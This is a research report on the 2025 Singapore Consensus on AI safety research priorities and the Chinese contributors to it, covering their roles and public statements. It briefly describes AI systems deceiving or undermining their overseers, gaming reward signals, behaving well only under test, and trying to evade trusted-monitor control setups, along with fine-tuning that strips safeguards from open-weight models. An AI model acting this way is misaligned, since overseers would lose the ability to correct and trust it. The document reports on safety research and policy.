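# Chinese contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities

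## The April 2025 Singapore conference and the document it produced

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of open problems in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It came out on 8 May 2025, twelve days after a one-day meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials. It is a research agenda and contains no rules. It is of interest partly because Americans, Europeans and Chinese are all listed as contributors, at a time when their countries and companies were competing over AI. Fifteen contributors worked at institutions based in mainland China.

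### The meeting of 26 April 2025

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's digital economy, organised the Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Before the meeting, the organisers wrote on the conference's *SCAI* page that they expected 50 guests. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials put the final attendance at over 100 experts from 11 countries. The meeting took place on 26 April 2025, and the document followed in May. A later IMDA event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, incorrectly dates the meeting to May.

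The safety meeting was timed around the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading academic gatherings on machine learning, which ran in Singapore from 24 to 28 April. Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore AI Research Week 2025* (2025) lists the meeting among some thirty events held around ICLR. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, explained the timing in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025). She put ICLR's attendance at some 8,500, said she believed it was the conference's first edition in Asia, and said that it made sense to organise a research week as well. IMDA could thus invite people who were already in Singapore.

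The meeting also had a political purpose. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) discusses it in light of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the joint declaration. The next summit, in India, was a year away. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore was a plausible place to correct it. Teo conceded that Singapore might not make the most advanced chips or models, but she could point to its work with the United States on aligning approaches to AI governance and to a 2024 digital policy dialogue with China that had AI safety and governance among its main subjects.

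The Singapore Consensus built on two earlier pieces of work. At the first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023, participants drew up 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on governance and safety. The more important source was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Montreal institute Mila, chaired the report, 33 governments backed it, and the British government published it early in 2025. The Singapore Consensus instead lists what researchers still have to find out. Its chapters on development and on control each open with a reference to the matching part of the report, and its passage on loss of control quotes the report's summary of expert opinion at length.

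### From draft to publication

The participants started from a consultation draft prepared by an Expert Planning Committee of eight academics. Its members, whom Teo thanked by name, were Bengio and Tegmark, Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person.

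The in-person part was short. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), which the organisers last updated two days before the event, Bengio was to open with a keynote on the safety report and future research, followed by 90 minutes on building trustworthy systems, an hour of breakout groups, 90 minutes on risk assessment and an hour on control. Excluding the breakouts, that left four hours for the whole field, or a little over two minutes per person if everyone had spoken. The committee's draft therefore probably fixed most of the structure, and written comments probably changed the wording more than speeches did, though no published record confirms this. If so, the eight drafters, two of whom came from Tsinghua, had far more influence on the result than an ordinary participant.

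The final text appeared on 8 May. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice published that day, the participants worked to "identify and demonstrate consensus" on technical priorities. When a meeting is meant to demonstrate consensus, drafters have a reason to drop whatever the participants cannot agree on, or to word it loosely. The same notice calls the text a living document, open to further views from researchers. A version posted in June 2025 on arXiv, an open online archive of scientific papers, still bears the date 8 May.

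Governments discussed the document within three weeks. Teo (2025), in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, describes a closed-door meeting on 28 May of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. Technical experts presented the three research areas, and the officials acknowledged the Singapore Consensus as important for future conversations. The summary is the host's and does not name the countries. It is not evidence that Beijing or any other government adopted the document's research priorities.

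### Three areas of research

The Singapore Consensus uses a defence-in-depth model to divide AI safety research into three layers: risk assessment, trustworthy development and control. The model comes from safety engineering, where systems have several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not necessarily cause an accident.

Risk assessment is research on measuring how likely and how severe a harm from AI is, so that developers and governments can decide whether to act. In an uplift study, which is one part of this research, researchers give two groups of people the same job, such as planning a cyberattack in a test environment, but let only one group use the AI system. They then compare how far each group gets, and the difference is the uplift. These studies help researchers judge whether a person with bad intentions would get further with the model than without it, which ordinary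 tests of the model leave open. Some AI companies had already run such studies on planning biological attacks.

Results like these can feed into a risk threshold, a measured level of risk or capability at which a specified action becomes necessary. In an example from The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, tests revealing that a system helps with cyberattacks could trigger countermeasures, and competing companies could agree on the threshold together. The drafters called such work an area of mutual interest, their name for safety research that competitors gain from sharing. They wrote that current measurement methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and they wanted researchers to develop a proper metrology (a science of measurement) for AI risk.

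Trustworthy development is research on specifying, building and verifying systems that behave as intended. Developers specify the behaviour they want and check that it is what users and society need. They then build a system to that specification and test whether the system meets it. Each step can fail separately. For example, a chatbot that learns to say what users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions, which is a fault in the specification even though the system meets it.

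One task at the building stage is to find safeguards for open-weight models that survive tampering. Anyone can download and modify these models' trained parameters. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the Singapore Consensus reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful examples often remove this safeguard. The proposals include changing the data from which a model first learns and deliberately teaching it harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

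Control is research on monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Much of it resembles ordinary computer security, with logs, filters, off-switches and checks on who is using a service. The harder part deals with systems that might work against their overseers. In one approach, a weaker model that researchers trust monitors a stronger one that they do not. The weaker model checks the stronger model's proposed actions and blocks suspicious ones or passes them to a human. Researchers then assume that the stronger model is trying to evade the monitoring, and measure how often the arrangement still works. The Singapore Consensus suggests combining several such arrangements and estimating their joint chance of success. It also warns that some known techniques might not work on systems that outperform humans. Beyond single systems, control includes research on tracing where models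 and AI-generated content come from, and on preparing society for disruption.

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus could support every research task it lists without agreeing on how great the dangers were. The clearest example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. The document has one section on assessing that risk and another on controlling very capable systems, but it states that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It repeats the International AI Safety Report's findings that the general-purpose AI of early 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, and that opinions of its likelihood over the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

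### Limits of the document

The document covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which includes language models, models that also handle images and sound, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It excludes policy research, and The Decoder noted that the drafters deliberately left out political questions. In the later edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add societal resilience as a fourth area but still call their text "not a policy document".

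The Singapore Consensus does not separate research from policy entirely. Its control tasks include hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in chips that report or restrict what people run on them, and it notes that these could help to verify compliance with international agreements. It treats the main obstacle as an engineering problem and does not discuss which agreements these would be, or on whose terms. The organisers also wanted the research to inform policy, and Teo told the participants that they would discuss how to turn it into "real, effective policy". Still, the document takes no position on export controls for chips or on the content of any country's AI law. These matters were outside its remit, so a contributor's silence on them is not evidence of their views.

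The contributors spoke as individuals. The employer listed beside each name shows where that person worked and does not commit the employer to anything. News coverage made this a little less clear. Davies wrote of representatives from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and of leaders from 11 countries, and Tegmark told her that the companies had "sent people" to Singapore. They may well have, but a company, university or state institute can send an employee to a meeting without endorsing what comes out of it.

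The document also doesn't record votes, dissent or who proposed what. The list of contributors therefore shows who took part, but not what each person asked for, opposed or merely tolerated. Finding out which priorities the Chinese contributors cared about requires comparing the text with their public statements, the research they and their colleagues went on to do, and what their institutions did.

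## Who took part from Chinese institutions

The Singapore Consensus gives an institution for each contributor, and for fifteen people that institution is in mainland China. This report counts those fifteen as the Chinese contributors, whatever their names or nationalities. Counting by name would be less accurate. Jiahao Chen, for example, is an author of the document, but the Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts*, an undated list from before the 2025 meeting, identifies Chen as the owner of a company called Responsible AI LLC. The Consensus doesn't record nationality, so the count can't be based on that either. Counting by institution ignores earlier jobs and second posts, although many careers span institutions inside and outside mainland China.

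Eight of the fifteen contributors from Chinese institutions came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other seven came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two AI institutes, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation working on AI safety and governance.

| Institution | Contributor | Post or field | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Public policy, innovation policy, crisis management, global governance | Governance |
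| Tsinghua University | Zhang Ya-Qin | AI science; founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research | Technical |
| Tsinghua University | Huang Minlie | Language models and dialogue systems | Technical |
| Tsinghua University | Xu Wei | Not established | Unclear |
| Tsinghua University | Xu Rongwu | Not established | Unclear |
| Tsinghua University | Li Xiaojian | PhD candidate, field not established | Unclear |
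| Tsinghua University | Dong Ting | Fellow, Center for International Security and Strategy | Governance |
| Tsinghua University | Wang Jingyu | Institute for AI International Governance | Governance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao | Not established | Unclear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Wang Jingren | AI policy | Governance |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Brain-inspired AI; ethics, safety and governance of AI | Both |
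| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Fan Jinyu | Not established | Unclear |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Dai Juntao | Safety of large language models | Technical |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse | Founder and chief executive; AI safety and governance | Governance |
| Concordia AI | Kwan Yee Ng | Senior programme manager | Governance |

### Technical researchers and governance scholars

Three of the fifteen are clearly technical people, though of different kinds. Zhang Ya-Qin spent much of his career running technology businesses. According to the Institute for AI Industry Research's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he was a Microsoft executive for 16 years, including time as managing director of its Asian research laboratory, and then president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. Tsinghua University's *YA-QIN ZHANG* lists autonomous driving and cloud computing among his responsibilities at Baidu.

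Huang Minlie is a language researcher who gave a keynote in 2024 on subjects close to those of the Singapore Consensus. According to the announcement, *Prof. Minlie Huang*, he planned to cover weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. He also planned to cover automated red-teaming, where software looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Minlie HUANG* (2025) describes work much further from the Consensus, on question answering, dialogue systems and sentiment analysis. That profile looks out of date, because it credits him with over 50 papers and the rank of associate professor, while the 2024 announcement credits him with more than 150 papers and a full professorship.

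Dai Juntao was a researcher at the Beijing Academy of AI's centre for the safety of large language models, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). The evidence here is only a job title, which suggests that Dai did safety research but doesn't show which problems Dai worked on.

The governance side is larger, with six people. Its most senior member is Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, who was dean of the university's School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025), he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and taught in Washington before returning to China in 1996. Dong Ting works on international security. Wang Jingyu's institute studies international AI governance, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jingren WANG* (2025) lists Wang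 Jingren as an AI policy researcher.

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* also mentions an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, advisory work for AI companies and think tanks, and a co-edited Chinese book on AI governance. Kwan Yee Ng's role is the least certain of the six. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025) gives only the title of senior programme manager, which at an organisation such as Concordia AI could also cover technical projects.

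Zeng Yi's research interests range from brain-inspired AI to philosophy, ethics and governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). He directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems more capable than humans in line with human intentions. He has also advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI.

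The research fields of the remaining five are hard to determine. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Xiaojian LI* (2025) lists Li Xiaojian as a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua but gives no subject. The document lists institutions for Xu Wei, Xu Rongwu and Fan Jinyu, but Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences cover so many fields that the affiliations reveal little. Lu Chaochao's affiliation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is more specialised, but it employed Wang Jingren as a policy researcher, so Lu's field is also unclear. Matching the five to researchers of the same name would be guesswork, particularly for a name as common as Xu Wei.

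Of the fifteen contributors, six work on governance and three on technical research, which is surprising for a document that excludes policy research. Zeng falls in between, and the other five are unplaced. If all five turned out to be technical researchers, the technical side would lead by eight to six. A policy scholar may care a great deal about monitoring AI systems after release but will probably not publish a new method for doing it, so later technical papers from Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Laboratory are weak evidence of what their governance scholars wanted in Singapore.

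The fifteen also differed greatly in standing. They included a dean who advises the state and a doctoral candidate, whose chances of influencing Chinese policy are far from equal. None is listed under a ministry or regulator, but two had official advisory posts. Xue chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, and Zeng sits on the board of a body listed in his profile as the National Governance Committee for Next Generation Artificial Intelligence. These are probably the same body, since the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* gives the name of Xue's committee as the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI governance. Such posts give both men a way to bring the document's ideas to Chinese officials, but they don't make the two men's contributions an official Chinese position.

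### Why Tsinghua supplied more than half

Tsinghua's eight contributors came from several parts of the university, but three have ties to one small institute, the Institute for AI International Governance. Xue directs it, Zhang Ya-Qin is one of its academic members, and the document lists it as Wang Jingyu's affiliation.

Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin were also the two Tsinghua members of the Expert Planning Committee. It would be normal for them to have suggested colleagues, which could explain part of Tsinghua's large share, but the organisers did not publish who proposed whom. Tsinghua is also one of China's leading universities for AI and might have sent several people to any meeting of this kind.

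The earlier list of experts is probably that of the first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023. Five of its 42 names, about 12 per cent, are listed under institutions in mainland China: Qi Yuan of Fudan University, Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Tse. In 2025 the share was at most 15 per cent, or fifteen of more than 100 participants. The Chinese share was much the same at both meetings, but the mix of institutions changed. Tsinghua went from one person, a professor of medicine, to eight, while Fudan and Peking University, which both had active AI researchers on the earlier list, had nobody among the fifteen. Tse is the only Chinese contributor in 2025 who also appears under a mainland institution on the earlier list.

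Having two planners from Tsinghua could explain this shift, and so could the change of subject. The first meeting covered broad questions about the future of AI, while the second covered only safety research. The two lists aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The borderline case of Zhang Hongjiang

Zhang Hongjiang took part in both meetings, but the 2025 document lists him under Singapore organisations. *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), the Singapore Conference on AI's guest list, describes him as co-founder and chairman of the company WIZ.AI and chief adviser to the One North Foundation. He is therefore not a Chinese contributor under the rule, and counting him would raise the total to sixteen.

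Excluding him is uncomfortable because of his earlier role. The list from before 2025 gives him as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, the institute that employed Dai Juntao. The Singapore Conference on AI does not mention that post in 2025, which suggests he had given it up, though short biographies often omit some posts. He must in any case have known China's AI research institutions well, probably better than some of the fifteen did. He therefore belongs in a count of people in Singapore who could explain how Chinese laboratories work, but he adds nothing to a list of the Chinese institutions represented there, because Dai already represents the academy.

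### Roles in the drafting and at the meeting

People from Chinese institutions held two of the eight places on the Expert Planning Committee, well above their share of the participants. None of the five writing coordinators, who put the text together, was from a Chinese institution.

The consultation draft gave Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin an early chance to add a subject or keep one out. But the coordinators worked on the text itself, where small choices can matter, such as whether a research task "should" or "could" inform regulation. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin may have approved such choices as members of the committee. Xue was a policy scholar, so the committee's Chinese expertise on technical detail came mainly from Zhang Ya-Qin. Its other members included several of the best-known researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

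Roles at the event are harder to compare because the programme from the Singapore Conference on AI does not name any panellists. *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news item from Dong's own centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that Dong sat on the panel for the risk assessment session and took part in the discussion of the conference report.

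The item is generally plausible but not entirely accurate. It dates the conference to 26 to 27 April, whereas the organisers describe a single day. It also omits "safety" from the document's title, giving it as the "Singapore Consensus on Global Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence". This may have been a working title or a loose translation, as the item is dated 30 April, eight days before the document's publication. Neither slip is a reason to doubt the panel seat, which makes a scholar of international security, rather than one of the technical researchers, the Chinese contributor with a documented speaking role in a session on measuring risk.

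### Contributors and authors

The arXiv version of the Singapore Consensus, posted in June 2025, has an author list whose names differ slightly from those in the document's own list of contributors. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI (2025) reproduces the arXiv list on its page about the document. The arXiv list has 88 entries for 86 people, because Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee each appear twice, Lee the second time as "Wan Lee Sie".

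Fourteen of the fifteen Chinese contributors are among the 86 authors, making up about 16 per cent of the total. The exception is Wang Jingren of Shanghai AI Laboratory, whom the Singapore Conference on AI also describes as a contributor. Wang's absence is less notable because others are missing too. The author list has nobody from Anthropic or Meta, although the document names people from both companies. It also omits Joey Zhou of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, who is on the organisers' guest list. More than 100 people were at the meeting, so there must be other attendees who are not authors.

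The organisers have not explained these gaps. An author may need an employer's permission, or may not have answered an email in time. Wang's name stayed in the document's own list of contributors, so the omission is not good evidence that Wang withdrew support.

The author list's alphabetical order is unreliable for finding Chinese names. Wang Jingyu is listed under J and Dong Ting under T, apparently because whoever compiled the list took their given names for surnames. The first eight authors are the planners, who are listed alphabetically among themselves, and this is the only reason Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin come seventh and eighth.

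### No Chinese developer on the list

The document lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, all American companies or parts of one. It lists nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

Some of the fifteen had ties to Chinese companies, but these ties were old or indirect. Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu more than five years before the meeting. Huang had collaborated with Tencent, Baidu and Sogou, as well as Microsoft and Google, according to the Singapore Conference on AI. The document does not list either of them as a company employee.

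It is unknown why no Chinese developer took part. The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* describes the guests as leading minds from academia, industry and government, but does not explain how the organisers chose them. The news item on Dong mentions an invitation, so at least some guests were invited. There is no public list of invitees, and no Chinese company publicly declined an invitation. The companies may not have been invited, they may have declined, or an employee who wanted to go may not have got permission.

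Distance is a poor explanation for why nobody came from a Chinese developer, because the ICLR conference was running in Singapore that same week. A scheduling accident is also less likely because the earlier list of experts had nobody from a Chinese developer either, though it included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Both absences are equally consistent with the organisers having few contacts in Chinese companies and with those companies having little interest in coming.

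The absence of employees from Chinese developers matters most for the proposals that depend on competitors. The Singapore Consensus expresses hope that rival developers will share some safety research, and its risk thresholds would be more useful if all developers stopped at the same point. University researchers can work out how to measure such a threshold, but they can't promise that DeepSeek or Alibaba will hold back a model that crosses it. The employees of American companies who were in Singapore couldn't bind their companies either, but they could take the proposals back to colleagues who make those decisions. Someone from outside would have had to take the proposals to the Chinese developers.

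### China's AI safety institute

WIRED reported that experts from China's AI safety institute took part, but the Singapore Consensus lists nobody under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the group of institutions that had been China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes since February 2025.

Shared membership may be the explanation. CnAISDA is a group of institutions, so someone could speak for it or work on its projects while holding a post at a university or laboratory, and the document would list only the university or laboratory. A journalist who asked whether China's safety institute was there might well have been told that it was.

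Zeng Yi's second title is another possible explanation for WIRED's wording. The Singapore Consensus lists him under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the Singapore Conference on AI also gives his title as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In a list of guests, that institute is easy to mistake for a national AI safety institute on the British or American model. WIRED's wording fits either explanation, and the Consensus lists no contributors under CnAISDA. The WIRED report therefore does not prove that the association sent a delegation or had any part in choosing the research priorities.

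## What the Chinese participants said in public

There is very little record of what the Chinese contributors said at the conference itself. The Center for International Security and Strategy reported that Dong Ting sat on the risk assessment panel, but it quoted nothing from the discussion. When the Singapore Consensus came out on 8 May 2025, Xue Lan called it "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" in an era of geopolitical fragmentation, in a statement quoted by Davies. He was praising the cooperation, and his remark applies equally to all three research areas.

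A second remark credited to Xue in Davies's article, a display quotation about rival governments not wanting "nuclear blow-ups", is almost certainly not his, because the body of the article attributes the same words to Tegmark. The article also wrongly calls Xue the dean of Tsinghua University. He is dean of its Schwarzman College.

Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin probably had some say in which subjects got a session, since they sat on the Expert Planning Committee, which Teo credited with shaping the programme. She didn't say who had asked for which subjects. It isn't certain that all fifteen attended. The Singapore Conference on AI labels guests such as Fazl Barez of Oxford "Participant" but Wang Jingren "Contributor", without explaining the difference. Wang may have commented on the draft without coming to Singapore.

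Most of the evidence for what the Chinese contributors wanted therefore comes from other occasions. Statements from before April 2025 are more useful than later ones, because the conference can't have influenced them.

### The 2024 paper in *Science*

The journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* on 20 May 2024, eleven months before the conference. Its roughly 25 authors included Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner who is not one of the fifteen. Xue's school at Tsinghua reprinted the text a week later with a Chinese translation, under the title *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

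The paper has an explicit list of research priorities, in two groups. The first covers the breakthroughs that Xue, Zhang and their co-authors thought necessary for reliably safe AI:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output;
- making systems behave predictably in new situations;
- understanding how models work internally;
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI affects;
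- preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system taking over the reward signal that its developers use to train it.

The second group is meant to help governments regulate AI and to limit the damage when other measures fail. It includes testing whether a system has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them. Inclination is difficult to test because an advanced system might behave well only during tests. The group also includes assessing risks to society and building defences against AI-enabled influence operations, cyberattacks and biological threats.

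The co-authors estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

They also explained why measurement matters for policy. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can't reliably rule one out, because the same model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. Anyone who relies on a model staying below a red line therefore needs a wide safety margin, and better tests would allow a narrower one. The co-authors wanted rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to present safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, as companies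 already do in aviation and for medical devices.

Many of the earlier document's research tasks have counterparts in the Singapore Consensus, including risk assessment, tests for dangerous behaviour and resilience. Much of the earlier document's governance half was outside the Singapore Consensus's scope. Xue is a governance scholar and may have cared most about that half. If so, the Singapore Consensus was poorly suited to what he wanted.

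The Chinese translation is less faithful in the governance half. The English calls for regulators to mandate whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the registration of key information on frontier systems, but the Chinese mentions only registration. It also changes what regulators "can and should" require to what they can require. The reprint doesn't name a translator, and the translation shortens other passages too, so these changes are not good evidence of Xue's views. Still, Chinese readers of this version got a somewhat milder proposal than the one he had put his name to.

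### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Zhang Ya-Qin had a larger part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on a statement about the risks of advanced AI. He convened the first in October 2023 with Yao, Bengio and Russell. Convening a series takes more commitment than signing a text, so IDAIS is better evidence of Zhang's interests than the *Science* paper is.

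The following table combines IDAIS's own record of the first four meetings with Tsinghua's reports on the fifth.

| Meeting | Main requests | Chinese contributors who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety assurance from developers, research on verification | Lu Chaochao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin |
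| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations and monitoring, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | Unclear; Xue Lan attended |
| London, April 2026 | Thresholds for cyber capability, testing before release, safeguards against biological misuse | Zhang Ya-Qin; others unclear |

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the three from before the Singapore conference. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the signatories wanted to ban the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The group presented this proposal the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the hosts' account.

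A prohibition of this kind goes further than a research priority, since someone can favour research on whether models can copy themselves without wanting to ban every model that can. The statement also had a different audience. The AGORA database of AI governance documents lists it as *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and classifies it as applying mainly to governments. Xue, Zeng and Zhang had thus supported a stronger measure in Beijing than any they could have put in a research agenda.

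The main research request in Venice was for verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer's or a state's safety claims are true. The sessions also covered early warning thresholds. *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, publicised his part in the meeting. IDAIS lists Lu Chaochao as a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Lu is probably one of the technical members of the fifteen.

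IDAIS does not list the other eleven contributors as signatories. This is weak evidence that they disagreed, because most signatories were senior and several of the eleven were not.

Chinese developers were absent from Singapore, but Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, as did Ong Chen Hui, an executive at IMDA, which organised the Singapore conference. Neither a lack of interest in AI safety nor a lack of contacts therefore convincingly explains Zhipu's absence.

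### Statements since the conference

The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, held three months after the Singapore conference, was about deception by AI systems. According to its statement, some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. This sounds more alarming than the Singapore Consensus, which stated that AI still lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The two are compatible, since a model can deceive its testers in an experiment and still be unable to escape human control. Xue took part as a governance expert. IDAIS marks only Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a signatory in Shanghai, but its list looks incomplete.

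Zhang's clearest later position is in the statement from the London meeting of 17 to 19 April 2026. Its signatories expected non-state groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Zhang and Yao signed the statement. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

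The signatories proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and the developer might have to delay making it widely available. The signatories wanted a legal compact and considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The proposal is much more definite than the general case for risk thresholds in the Singapore Consensus, as it specifies the kind of capability, the action and the legal form.

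The London statement is also strict about open-weight models. The signatories said delay matters most for these models because nobody can take them back after release. They asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data, but conceded that filtering would not be enough in the long term. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the wider risks ahead.

Xue gave an interview to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at the end of July 2026. In the English translation by the newsletter Pekingnology, he divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and disruption to society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge. In his view, humans must keep ultimate control over AI systems, and a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers "must be avoided".

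The setting calls for some caution, because Xue was repeating a concern that Xi Jinping had just endorsed. Two weeks earlier, Xi had called in a speech for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But Xue had signed the Beijing statement, with its red line against autonomous self-improvement, more than two years before he spoke. Of the priorities linked to Xue, this one has the best support, because he took the same position before and after the Singapore conference.

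He also supported official policy in the interview, praising China's plans to help developing countries use AI. He argued that these countries could benefit greatly from applying the technology even if they couldn't develop the largest models themselves. He wanted the wealth from AI to reach people beyond the companies behind it. A technical research agenda hardly covers these questions of access and distribution.

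Of the Chinese participants, Zeng Yi has expressed the most alarm. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that year he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of coordination, so it had a reason to choose striking ones.

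Xue was on the same panel. The memo groups him with Zeng and Yao as worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes him only as complaining that regional and bilateral AI agreements are fragmented and less effective than they should be. The *Science* paper, which names human extinction as a possible outcome, would have been better evidence of that worry.

Brian Tse and Zeng both signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* as individuals. The statement, which probably dates from July 2025, covers risks that arise where AI and the life sciences overlap.

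### Where their priorities differ

These people stressed different things, though none publicly contradicted another. In the London statement, Zhang supported thresholds, tests and restrictions on particular dangerous capabilities. Xue's remarks were mostly about whether governments can keep up with the technology and who benefits from it. Zeng doubted that anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. Huang Minlie's 2024 keynote was more technical, and its planned topics included the supervision and automated testing of models.

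Xue and Zeng also described the relationship between humans and advanced AI differently. Xue accepted the popular description of AI as a partner, provided that humans keep ultimate control. Zeng told the Security Council that people had not yet given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. His remark implies that control may not be enough and that such a system would need its own reasons to treat people well. Zeng's view calls for research on how humans and AI could coexist, while Xue's leads more directly to research on monitoring and intervention. Both could be pursued together, but they would compete for money and researchers.

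The Chinese participants also differed in how openly they supported a pause in AI development. Zeng signed a call for one in 2023. Xue told *People's Daily* in 2026 that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly and talked instead about the danger of self-improving AI.

Xue's priorities and Zhang's could conflict over access. Xue wanted developing countries to have AI they could adapt to their own needs, while the London signatories wanted to delay some open-weight releases and limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to approved users. Most useful applications, such as support for a neglected language, don't require those capabilities. The priorities would conflict if a model that developing countries wanted to download and adapt also crossed a cyber threshold.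 Xue did not discuss that case in the interview.

### What these statements can show about the conference

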